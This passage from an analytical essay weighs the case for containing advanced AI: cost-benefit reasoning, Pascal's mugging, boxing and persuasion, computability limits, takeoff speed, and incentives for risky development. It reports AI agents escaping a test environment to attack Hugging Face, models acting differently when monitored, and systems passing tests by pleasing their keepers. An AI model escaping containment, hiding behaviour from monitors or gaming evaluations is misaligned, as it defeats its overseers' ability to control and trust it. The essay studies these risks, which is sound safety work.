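The same figures give a different result when used to decide whether to start the project. Containment lowers the project's risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, which saves an expected $500 million. But if the project would not otherwise exist, starting it raises its risk from zero to 1 in 20,000, an expected loss of $500 million. The barriers cost another $100 million. Starting the project would therefore be justified only if its benefits, including any reduction in danger elsewhere, exceeded its other costs by more than $600 million.

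None of the four premises shows that controlled development would be justified if uncontrolled emergence is unlikely. The first is a prediction that someone may build AGI, and a project can't use its own plans as evidence for that. Building early systems is less dangerous if they are weak, but that is not a reason to accept the danger. Extra safeguards are good practice only once there is a system to contain. Being able to run experiments is a benefit of building, but knowing how to control AGI is useful mainly if someone is going to have it.

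A commenter on the essay described a similar choice. Suppose that someone plans a particle accelerator of unprecedented power, that experts disagree about whether it will create a black hole and destroy the Earth, and that everyone agrees the physics is poorly understood. Should they build it? The commenter's opponent, though sceptical about AI risk, said no, and that ideally they should first become confident enough in its safety for the expected benefits to outweigh the risk.

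### The case for doing nothing

Some people reject even the conditional claim because they think AI risk needs no response at all. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that anyone who ignores the risk completely must confidently believe at least one of four propositions:

1. AGI is very remote.
2. AGI would pose no major risk.
3. Very little effective work is possible yet.
4. It would not matter if AGI destroyed humanity.

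They argue against being confident in the first because experts disagree widely and people who predict AGI don't get the quick feedback that builds reliable expertise. This also counts against being sure that AGI is near. The proposition has become harder to believe since they wrote, now that several companies openly pursue AGI and some forecasters expect AI to match the best human research teams in 2027.

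Proponents of containment argue that an AGI wouldn't have to be superintelligent to be dangerous, because it could copy itself many times and the copies might coordinate better than people do. They also argue that it is not too early to work on safety, because research might show that whole classes of design are unsafe, and developers should learn this before investing heavily in them.

A few writers have defended the last proposition. Eric Dietrich argued that people do so much harm to one another and to other species that their extinction would not matter, provided machines kept humanity's good qualities. Hugo de Garis argued that the survival of one planet's inhabitants does not matter on a cosmic scale. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer that much about people is worth preserving, and that humanity could improve without anyone having to die.

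A defender of inaction can combine several doubts rather than be certain of any one proposition, but moderate doubts are not enough when the possible loss is far larger than the cost of containment. Suppose that someone sees a 50% chance that AGI will arrive soon, a 10% chance that it would then cause a disaster, and a 10% chance that containment would prevent that disaster. On these estimates, containment reduces the risk of disaster by 0.5 percentage points, which is worth $50 billion if the disaster would cause a loss of $10 trillion. To reject containment that costs $100 million, a sceptic would have to put all three chances at about 2%, or one of them very close to zero.

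Sotala and Yampolskiy also compare AI with asteroids. Many models imply that an impact large enough to threaten civilisation happens at most once every 500,000 years, though some allow for one every 100,000 years. Even the higher rate gives a chance of less than 0.1% per century, yet most people think that preventing impacts is worth studying. Sotala and Yampolskiy consider AGI within a century much more likely than that, and see a reasonable chance that it would then gain power very quickly. They conclude that the risk deserves at least some study. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* makes a similar point about "planet killer" asteroids. It puts the chance of an impact at between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per century, and notes that most people are still glad somebody is looking for them.

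A sceptic in the 2014 discussion used asteroids to argue the opposite. Astronomers who gave an asteroid a 0.1% chance of hitting the Earth in 2040 would be relying on telescopes and calculation, while someone who gave AI a 50% chance of causing extinction by then would be relying on a chain of inference that a single new argument might overturn.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, explain that the asteroid estimate is better because it draws on kinds of data and theory that nobody has for AI. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide.

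A reader of their essay identified another difference between asteroids and AI. Asteroids threaten the Earth whatever people do, so it is easy to estimate the risk if nobody acted. AI threatens people only if they build it, and companies work on making it controllable anyway because customers want products that follow instructions.

The asteroid comparison is a good reply to anyone who dismisses AI risk merely because it is improbable. It does not estimate that risk, and it does not support building AGI under controlled conditions, because asteroid defence does not involve creating the threat in order to practise stopping it.

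### Pascal's mugging

Sceptics also object that multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can justify almost anything. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates the problem with an unarmed mugger who asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. While the offer is in money, Pascal can refuse, because he finds larger promises less believable. The mugger then claims to have magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that this is true, and that the mugger will keep his word, at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The contents of the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal hands over the wallet because the expected gain is 100 happy days and he gives up only one.

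The 2014 sceptic thought that appeals to expected value led to the same trap, and imagined four risks:

| Probability | Value of preventing it | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 20 | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁶ | 1 million |

Anyone who simply maximises expected value will work on the last risk, even though it is absurdly unlikely. The sceptic's opponent accepted that choice, but said that there was probably a limit to how much they valued anything, so a Pascal's mugger could take only a limited amount from them. If the limit were a billion, preventing the last risk would be worth practically nothing.

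Limits have a drawback too. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue that every decision theory is either "timid" or "reckless". A timid theory sometimes rules out taking a small risk however large the possible payoff, while a reckless one lets a large enough prize outweigh almost any odds.

The case for containment doesn't depend on solving Pascal's mugging. The cost test fixes the loss at $10 trillion, however large a loss someone imagines, so spending $100 million on containment is justified only if it lowers the probability of disaster by at least 1 in 100,000. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* argues that worries about mugging are out of place for risks of one in a million or more, because people routinely guard against such risks. Pilots, for example, plan for engine failure before every take-off, though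 a jet engine fails only about once in 400,000 flight hours and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. The break-even point for containment is ten times the paper's one-in-a-million threshold.

The problem returns if supporters count everyone who might ever be born, because the potential loss is then so large that almost any reduction in risk seems worth pursuing. The same problem arises in a more realistic story. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and appeals only to plausible facts about the long-term future and a tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it.

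People worried about AI often reply that the probability of catastrophe isn't tiny. Bengio cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing harm on the scale of extinction, and adds that losses don't have to be infinite to be unacceptable. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people working in AI safety put the chance of extinction within a decade at figures such as 10%, 20% or 50%.

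Thornley (2026) points out in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that this reply uses the wrong probability. The relevant probability is the chance that an action changes the outcome. Imagine that God will toss a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell, and a stranger offers to fix the result in exchange for your wallet. This is still a mugging even though the chance of hell is 50%, because the chance that the stranger can change the result is tiny. Thornley thinks that people who work on AI safety have a large enough chance of making a difference for their work not to be a mugging, partly because they are only a few steps away from the heads of governments and laboratories.

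Containment passes this stricter test if it removes even a small part of a substantial risk. If the risk is 5%, barriers costing $100 million need to remove only one part in 5,000 of it. However, that figure is for the whole world's risk, and one project's barriers reduce only that project's share. If ten projects shared the risk equally, each project's barriers would need to remove one part in 500 of its own risk.

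Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept the 5%. They point to a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022, in which AI experts and professional forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the forecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures too close to zero to read off the graph of the results.

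Past success can't show which forecasters to believe about rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who makes the same forecasts, except that the rival never gives a probability below 1%. Showing reliably that the rival was worse would take about a hundred million forecasts or about a trillion, depending on the scoring method. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every rare danger without anyone being able to tell from past results.

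They still recommend that governments adopt policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that policies should also do good if the risk is high. Light containment meets both conditions, because it is cheap and protects against ordinary bugs and hackers. Heavy containment is harder to defend if the risk is negligible, because it would have few other uses.

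Bengio agrees that nobody has a quantitative model of AI risk, but thinks the expert surveys still provide important information, roughly as economists' long-term predictions do. One way to use such uncertain figures is to discount them. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* warns that the more speculative a measure is, the further its actual value will tend to fall below the best estimate. In the earlier example, containment saved an expected $500 million. Dividing this by ten to allow for speculation leaves $50 million, which is less than containment costs.

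At the risk levels that most of the tournament's participants gave, containment is still worthwhile after the same discount. Suppose the risk is 0.38%, the professional forecasters' median, and good barriers at every major project would together remove a tenth of it. The expected saving is $3.8 billion, or $380 million after dividing by ten. That would cover barriers costing $100 million per project at three projects, but not at ten, and only if the barriers worked well enough to remove that tenth of the risk.

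## Whether containment can hold long enough to be useful

How much containment reduces risk depends on how capable the contained system is. Few people doubt that a sealed computer can hold a program much less capable than the people guarding it. People disagree about whether containment can work for systems near or above human ability, and whether researchers can learn enough from weaker systems before building stronger ones.

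### Holding a mind cleverer than its keepers

Keepers can deliberately block only the escape routes they think of, and a more intelligent system will think of more. The commenter who raised this in 2014 added that the number of things a system might try grows exponentially. If it can choose among ten actions at each step, there are 10 billion possible sequences of ten steps, and keepers who checked a million a day would need about 27 years. One barrier can block a whole class of sequences, so keepers don't have to check each one, but they do have to know which classes exist.

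Security software already depends on outside experts to find the flaws its makers miss, but no human expert can test it as a superhuman attacker would. Babcock and colleagues think people could probably fix every flaw in current isolation software that a person could find. But they see no reason to think the repaired software would contain a system more intelligent than people, or that such software ever will.

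Containment also depends on whether the people guarding an AI can resist being persuaded to release it. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another, the gatekeeper, into letting it out. Some gatekeepers gave in, even though their opponent was human. *How to Study Unsafe AGI’s safely* suggests that a trained gatekeeper could resist a much stronger opponent than any who had taken part. A sceptic in the comments argued that intelligence soon stops helping with persuasion, since polishing a sentence for a million years would not make it a hundred thousand times more persuasive than polishing it for ten. The sceptic also expected an AI to have little insight into people, which is harder to believe now that models learn from vast amounts of human writing.

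Keepers can make persuasion harder by restricting what a system can tell them. Yampolskiy has suggested allowing only yes-or-no answers. A hundred of these carry at most 100 bits, about as much as twelve characters of ordinary computer text. That is too little for the system to argue a case, but also too little for it to explain its reasoning. And a single false "yes" about whether a drug is safe could still do harm.

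Many defenders of containment, including Babcock and colleagues and the 2014 essayist, therefore promise only to buy time with weaker systems.

### A simulated world with no leaks

In *The Singularity*, a reply to commentators, the philosopher David Chalmers uses "AI+" for systems more intelligent than people and "AI++" for systems as far beyond the smartest people as people are beyond mice. *The leakproof singularity* (2009) reports a talk in which he suggested a safe route to both. Developers would create AI in a simulated world, give it no outside input and go slowly. They would also allow no "red pills", which let people leave a simulation in the film *The Matrix*.

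By 2010 Chalmers had concluded that a completely leakproof simulated world was impossible, or at least pointless. People can learn from a simulation only by observing it, and observing it lets out information that can affect what they do. Its creators will probably also keep some way of letting the system out, because many of the benefits depend on its acting in the real world. If a superintelligent system could talk to them, it could try to persuade them to release it by listing the diseases it would cure and the people who would die if they delayed.

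Forbidding conversation would not solve this, because a system that had read human texts could work out how its observers think and then behave inside the simulation in whatever way would persuade them to release it. Keepers would therefore have to stop information leaking in as well as out. Even then, the system might learn something about its designers from quirks in how its world was built.

Pretraining on human writing violates this rule from the start because it gives models much of the information that Chalmers wanted to withhold. A project that followed his rule would have to give up the method behind today's most capable systems.

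In his reply, Chalmers writes that observed simulations carry the greatest danger of leakage. He imagines superintelligent beings who leave millions of simulated universes running overnight and collect statistics at the end. AGI researchers instead want to watch a few systems closely.

Chalmers still thought an imperfect version worthwhile for early systems. Unlike a robot, a simulated AI cannot compete with people for space and energy or injure them directly. The computer that runs the simulation limits how fast the system can improve, and the people running it can slow the simulation down while they study it. They could also run the system's mind separately from the simulated physics. A system that explored its world would then never find its own brain, so it would have more trouble improving itself and, Chalmers expected, would conclude that mind and body are separate.

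He also noted that if the systems were conscious, switching off the simulation would be a form of genocide. Keepers who found a dangerous system might then have to leave it running in isolation, so its containment would have to last much longer than their research.

### What computability theory rules out

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue on mathematical grounds that total containment is impossible. They start from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this correctly in every case. If one could, somebody could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, making the prediction wrong.

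The argument about harm has five steps:

1. Suppose that a procedure called *Harm* always finishes, and correctly determines whether any program will harm people when run on any input.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program, *HaltHarm*, that runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then, if *T* stops, does something harmful.
3. *HaltHarm* harms people if *T* stops, and never reaches the harmful step if *T* runs for ever.
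4. Apply *Harm* to *HaltHarm*. The result also reveals whether *T* stops.
5. Since this works for every *T* and *I*, *Harm* would solve the halting problem. No procedure can do that, so *Harm* cannot exist.

For example, *T* could check the even numbers above 2 in order and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. A procedure that could always determine whether *HaltHarm* was dangerous would therefore settle Goldbach's conjecture and every other conjecture that a program could test in this way.

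The paper extends its argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program on any input and could harm people. Guaranteeing its safety would then mean checking every program. The researchers add that no procedure can recognise superintelligence in every case either. This follows from Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem, which covers every property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

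The proof shows that no single test can work on every program, always finish and never make a mistake. It leaves open whether people can contain a particular system. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge makes this point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers have also proved that an operating system does what its designers intended.

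Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They accept that formal verification, or proving that a program has certain properties, works for restricted kinds of program, such as train schedulers. They doubt it could work for a superintelligence, which would take in the state of the whole world and tackle problems as broad as poverty and climate change. CSER answers that developers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs, and that the problems people want solved are not arbitrary either, though it accepts that a complex program may still be very hard to predict in practice.

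The result also depends on how containment is defined. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if its keepers can stop it when there is reason to predict harm and let it act otherwise. A test that blocked every program it could not prove safe would let no harmful program through, but it would not meet this definition because it would also block many harmless ones. A computer that nobody ever switched on would be perfectly safe, but it would fail the definition for the same reason. The proof therefore makes Chalmers's conflict precise by showing that keepers who insist on perfect safety have to give up some harmless and perhaps valuable behaviour.

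Keepers who can tolerate some errors have another option. The 2021 paper accepts that approximate tests can work, with an error rate as small as anyone likes but never zero. Small error rates are less reassuring when a system can keep trying. Suppose a test misses one in a million harmful actions and a system attempts a million of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one action gets through is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%. The chance would be higher if the system learned where the test was weak.

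The halting problem no longer applies if keepers stop every program after an hour, because every program then halts. The keepers would still have to predict what a program could do to people in that hour, and the theorem does not show whether anyone can solve that practical problem.

The paper's busy beaver example illustrates how practical difficulty grows. Among simple programs of a given size, the busy beaver is the one that writes the most symbols before it stops. No method can identify busy beavers of every size, but people can identify small ones. The record program with five internal states writes 4,098 symbols in about 47 million steps, and in 2024 an online collaboration proved that no five-state program beats it. The six-state record cited in the paper is more than 10¹⁸²⁶⁷ symbols. For each size, some method will work, but the methods must become more complex without limit as the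 programs grow.

The theorem applies to ordinary software as much as to AI. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't start a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They consider it unclear whether a superintelligence would be safe in the same practical sense. That depends on the system's goals and abilities, which computability theory does not cover.

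Some summaries of the result were stronger than the proof. The first version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), called containment impossible, while the 2021 version limits the claim to "total containment" and adds the passage about approximate tests. The headline of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, left out that qualification. Alfonseca went further in an interview reported by Yuan (2021), where he said he thought full control of AGI would be impossible too and asked whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances. Nobody can, but prisons hold most of their inmates without predicting everything they will do.

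### How long the useful period lasts

If containment works only on weaker systems, its value depends on how long researchers have to learn from them. That period begins with the first system whose study will help make stronger systems safe, and it ends with the first system that the barriers cannot hold.

Suppose that a single number could measure capability, and that it doubled at regular intervals. If *S* is the capability of the first system worth studying and *H* is the level at which the barriers fail, then

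useful period = doubling time × log₂(*H*/*S*).

If the barriers fail at eight times the capability of the first useful system, the period lasts for three doublings.

| Doubling time | Barriers fail at 4 times *S* | At 8 times *S* | At 16 times *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
| 6 months | 1 year | 18 months | 2 years |
| 1 month | 2 months | 3 months | 4 months |
| 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |

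Barriers that can hold a system twice as capable extend containment by one doubling time, which is a year if progress is slow but a week if it is very fast. If the necessary research takes two years, barriers that fail at eight times *S* last long enough when capability doubles every year, but not when it doubles every six months.

Babcock and colleagues describe two patterns of progress. In a soft takeoff, capability rises gradually, so people have time to learn from experiments. In a hard takeoff, it rises very rapidly after some critical point, perhaps through an intelligence explosion. If capability first doubles in a year and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, three doublings take 21 months. Any number of doublings takes less than two years, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2. If a barrier held through the first three doublings, one a thousand times stronger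 would therefore hold for less than three months longer.

Real progress could fall anywhere between these patterns. METR tentatively found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. If that held for general ability, it would cut a three-year period to 18 months. That is still long enough for many experiments, but it would be much less useful for research that takes years to mature, such as developing the containment software itself.

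Some critics in effect deny that there is any useful period. They think that weak systems teach little about strong ones, and that any system similar enough to a superintelligence to be worth studying could already escape. In the formula, *H* would then be below *S*. Babcock and colleagues report a milder version of this worry from Yudkowsky, who pointed out that even during a soft takeoff, a system may become capable of new and undesirable plans as it overtakes people. Early lessons might then stop applying before the period ended.

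A project may also be unable to use the whole period. Its managers don't know exactly where *H* is, so they need to stop short of their best estimate. If barriers probably fail at eight times *S* but might fail at four, a cautious project gives up one of its three doublings. One of the 2014 commenters said that if a program improves by rewriting itself, developers may also be unable to freeze it at an interesting but safe level and keep running it, because the rewriting is part of how it works. They would have to start the next experiment from scratch.

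The formula assumes that capability keeps rising. If every developer stopped below *H*, the period could last as long as the stop did, and researchers could use it to strengthen the barriers. A project that stops only its own system does not prevent a rival from passing the same level.

### Whether good behaviour in a test carries over

Even if containment lasts long enough for thorough tests, researchers must still interpret the results. The paperclip-making system in the 2014 discussion behaved well only to win its release. Defenders of containment doubted that an early system would be intelligent enough to do this. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that if keepers halt all but the programs they like, a system could learn to please them by trying things at random and repeating whatever worked.

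Selection can cause this problem even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 systems, of which 100 are safe. Every safe system passes, and so do a fifth of the 900 unsafe ones. Of the 280 systems that pass, 180 are unsafe, so the test has reduced the unsafe share from 90% to 64%. Repeating the same test may not reduce it further, since the 180 could pass again for the same reasons.

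One defender of containment asked why a system that behaved perfectly in the box would need to leave it, since its keepers could use its answers from there. The reply was that a system affects the outside world whenever people act on its answers, so a boxed paperclip-maker could still increase the world's supply of paperclips. Someone else warned that copying a boxed system's code into another product would be a partial release.

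The defenders also proposed releasing only a substantially changed successor. This protects people from a system that has learned to pass its tests, but nobody has tested the successor, and the more it differs from the original system, the less the earlier results apply to it.

The 凤凰网科技 article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on research by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored. Bad behaviour in a test is still good evidence of danger, but good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety, especially if the system can tell that it is being tested.

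### Careless keepers and the evidence from 2026

Barriers that could hold a system in theory may fail because people run them badly. A critic of the 2014 essay raised the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters, which are good evidence of this. Neither disaster required a machine capable of outwitting its operators. Engineers had warned against launching Challenger in cold weather, and the Chernobyl reactor exploded during a safety test.

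AI developers have since had a serious failure of their own. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A report for METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

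How long containment stays useful depends on the barriers that developers actually use. In this incident, OpenAI's barriers failed against agents that it did not regard as superintelligent, even though it had a large security staff and strong reasons to avoid the embarrassment. The incident does not show that the best possible barriers would fail against these agents, since OpenAI was not using the heaviest containment yet proposed.

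The people containing AI systems are also finding it harder to see what those systems are doing. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for the AI Security Institute that many of the properties oversight relies on are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, concludes that containment is impossible without this visibility.

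If this continues, *H* could fall while capability rises, which would shorten the useful period. Suppose capability doubles every year and the barriers fail at eight times *S*. If weaker oversight also halved *H* every year, capability would reach *H* after 18 months instead of three years. The trend may not continue, because Taylor and colleagues measured it in current models and better monitoring could reverse it. But a project that relied on a long useful period would be assuming that oversight will improve, when recent evidence suggests it is getting weaker.

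That is a good reason for existing projects to strengthen their barriers and be ready to stop, but a poor reason to start a new one, because building the first system worth studying also brings the first system that nobody can contain closer.

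## Whether containment makes dangerous development more likely

Barriers can change who decides to build AGI as well as how safely they build it. Advice on containment makes a team safer if it was going to build AGI anyway, but it may also persuade a team to start that would otherwise have waited for a demonstrably safe design. If enough teams respond this way, good advice could increase the total risk.

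An early version of this objection appears in a thread under *Simplified Humanism, Positive Futurism* (Kevin, 2010), a LessWrong post about an interview with Yudkowsky. A commenter called red75 asked how far designing and recommending containment would reduce the risk of extinction, and suggested a comparison with condoms. Another commenter thought containment "almost completely worthless" for this purpose, because a self-improving AGI could escape from it. In reply, red75 withdrew the suggestion for a different reason, expressed as a formula.

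### The many-teams formula

Let *a* be the chance that a team does not build AGI before somebody works out how to make it safe. Let *s* be the chance that the team can stop what it builds before the system runs out of control. A team causes no disaster if it waits, or if it builds AGI and stops it in time, so its chance of causing none is *a* + (1 − *a*)*s*. The chance that at least one team causes a disaster is then

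risk = 1 − the product, over all teams, of [*a* + (1 − *a*)*s*].

This table applies the formula to ten identical teams:

| Situation | *a* | *s* | Chance that one team causes no disaster | Risk from all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No containment | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 65% |
| Containment, with teams as willing to wait as before | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 40% |
| Containment, with teams much less willing to wait | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 80% |
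| Break-even | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 65% |

Each team's chance of causing a disaster is (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*), where 1 − *a* is the chance that it builds a dangerous system and 1 − *s* is the chance that barriers fail to stop that system. Barriers that stop half of all dangerous systems halve this chance, but the benefit disappears if they also make teams twice as likely to build. Barriers do more harm than good if they multiply the chance of building by more than 1/(1 − *s*). Barriers that work 90% of the time would do net harm only if they made building more than ten times as likely. For barriers that work 10% of the time, an increase of more than about 11% would be enough.

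A team's decision to build depends on how well it thinks its barriers work, and red75 expected teams to be overconfident. Suppose the ten teams believe *s* is 0.5 and so lower *a* to 0.7, but *s* is really 0.1. The risk is then 96%.

The comment therefore proposed convincing every team that no precaution would let it stop an AGI. If half of the teams that would have built AGI waited as a result, *a* would rise from 0.9 to 0.95 and the risk would fall to 40%, the same as with barriers that work half the time. But a team that ignored the warning would have no barriers. The warning would also be false if barriers sometimes work, and developers who discovered this might stop believing other warnings.

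These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured *a* or *s*. The formula also treats teams as independent, which they are not. If all ten use the same barriers, which have a 50% chance of working for everyone and a 50% chance of working for nobody, the risk is 33% when *a* is 0.9 and 49% when *a* is 0.7. Encouragement still does harm, but it can't raise the risk above 50%, so these barriers remain better than none. But if one team's decision to build pushes its rivals to follow, encouraging a single team does more damage than the formula implies.

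### A false sense of security

Containment can also mislead a team that would have built AGI anyway. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that elementary barriers may give researchers a false sense of security and lead them to neglect other precautions.

Suppose that a team's other precautions would stop 40% of disasters, and that good barriers would stop half of the rest, for a total of 70%. If the team trusts the barriers so much that it drops its other precautions, it still stops 50%, which is more than the 40% it would stop without barriers. But if the barriers are weak and stop only 10%, a team that drops its other precautions stops far fewer disasters than if it had never installed barriers. Weak barriers are therefore the most likely to do harm, especially if they look strong.

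Sotala and Yampolskiy still include containment, along with regulation, among the most promising medium-term proposals, though they call it risky to rely on containment alone. They value it mainly as a first line of defence for teams that create AGI unexpectedly. The many-teams formula supports this view. Confidence in containment cannot have tempted a team to build AGI if the team never set out to build it, so giving that team containment software raises *s* without lowering *a*.

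Their survey also describes how owners might loosen containment later, particularly in fields where speed matters. Trading programs, for example, already make decisions in fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each one. People may also stop checking advice they have come to trust. The survey cites a concern that doctors might begin to automatically follow APACHE, a program that gives medical advice, and that its recommendations might become hard to challenge. The economist James Miller adds that somebody who was dying or losing a war might release a dangerous AGI for even a small chance of rescue.

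None of this can happen to a team that waited, because it has nothing to release. An estimate of *s* must therefore cover the system's whole lifetime, including years when its owners are under pressure to use it more freely.

### The doomed rock climber

The many-teams formula counts a team as safe once it has stopped its AGI, but the team may go on to build a stronger one. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that safety measures may postpone failure until AI is powerful enough to make the failure much worse.

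They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would improve her grip and help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. Without the chalk she will probably break a few bones, but with it she may climb high enough for the fall to kill her. Giving her the chalk would be irresponsible, even though it is a safety device.

The version of the argument about AI has four premises:

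1. A safety failure will certainly occur. The philosophers suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have at its first failure.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

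It follows that we should not provide safety measures, but the philosophers do not extend this to all precautions. Sterilising surgical instruments, for instance, does not make them more dangerous over time, so the second and third premises do not apply. They also note that if damage has a maximum, the argument works only until a failure might cause that much damage.

### Optimism, mitigation and holism

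*AI Safety* considers three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety can keep ahead of danger. The philosophers answer that having fewer disasters is not enough, since a longer wait for the next one would make it worse. Safety has to improve faster than danger grows, and they see three obstacles to this:

- **Bottlenecking.** Every safeguard depends at some point on people or devices that can fail, which limits how reliable it can be.
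- **The perfection barrier.** Each step towards perfect safety is harder than the last, as when a darts player aims at smaller and smaller targets. Causing damage takes no such precision.
- **Equilibrium fluctuation.** AI could help to make itself safe, but the same abilities could do harm. Even if the two stayed in balance on average, a brief lapse could be disastrous.

Mitigation means limiting the damage when a failure comes, so its supporters reject the second premise. The paper lists containment as a form of mitigation, citing Babcock and colleagues. It answers that damage is easier to cause than to undo, just as it is easier to throw a stone into a pond than to cancel the ripples. Mitigation may also delay failures or make their timing more variable. Variable timing raises the average damage if damage grows faster and faster the longer a failure takes to come. Suppose that damage equals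 the square of the number of years before failure. A failure that always comes in year 5 does 25 units of damage. If it is equally likely to come in year 1 or year 9, the average wait is still five years, but the average damage is 41 units.

The philosophers concede that if handles were fixed to the rock, the climber would get higher, but a fall might do less harm because she could grab a handle to slow it. Containment resembles the handles if it includes alarms and a working way to shut the system down, because these could limit the damage even after one barrier had failed. A barrier that only hides problems until it breaks is more like chalk, which helps a climber get higher but does not slow her fall.

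Holists accept that safety makes the first failure worse but argue that the overall result matters more. The paper considers three forms of this reply.

One objection is that a bigger first failure teaches people more, so they avoid later ones. The philosophers answer that their argument applies again to every later climb, and that people may be unable to apply lessons as fast as AI improves. People can also learn from experiments inside containment, which need no failure in the paper's sense. The argument about repeated climbs therefore does not apply to these experiments, but the concern about the speed of learning does.

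In another form of the argument, the benefits of AI outweigh even a final catastrophe. The philosophers consider this too speculative because a system able to cure cancer could also create a terrible virus.

The remaining form of the argument assumes that a catastrophe is coming whatever anyone does. In one example, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you do, the first successful attack kills fifteen times as many people, but you save 2,000 lives and cause no extra deaths. The philosophers agree that you should save the village, but reply that nobody can be so certain about AI. A small disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a larger one, while an appearance of safety might attract funding and make the catastrophe happen sooner.

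That reply is reasonable, but it weakens their own case. The village example shows that minimizing the first failure is the wrong aim unless a small failure prevents bigger ones. If the climber will get up and try again from the same height, withholding chalk gains her very little.

### Where the argument needs failure to be inevitable

Safety measures can change how bad a failure is and, unless failure is certain either way, how likely it is. Suppose a project without safety measures is certain to fail and lose 100 units. Safety measures raise the loss from a failure to 1,000 units but cut the chance of failure to 5%. The expected loss falls from 100 units to 50, even though a failure would be ten times worse.

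Whether failure is inevitable depends on how the risk changes as AI improves. If each new generation of AI has a 10% chance of a disastrous failure, the chance of getting through 22 generations without one is about 10%, and it approaches zero as more generations follow. If the chance of failure starts at 10% but halves with each generation, the total risk never exceeds 19%. The three obstacles in *AI Safety* are reasons to doubt that the risk can keep falling like this. If fallible people and machines keep it from ever dropping below 1% per generation, failure is certain in the long run, but only if development never stops. Developers who stop after ten generations at 1% face a total risk of just under 10%.

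The premise that failure is certain is more plausible for containment than for safety measures in general. Many supporters of containment already expect any barrier to fail against a sufficiently capable system. Developers who keep raising capability and rely on barriers alone are in the climber's position. They can escape it if they solve alignment or stop raising capability while the barriers still hold.

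People who accept the whole argument could also try to restrict AI development instead of letting AI fail early. The paper mentions a ban on certain AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of the argument. If failure really is certain, these measures would be much better than an early failure, because even the smallest failure, as the philosophers define it, kills 10,000 people.

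### What safety devices did to behaviour elsewhere

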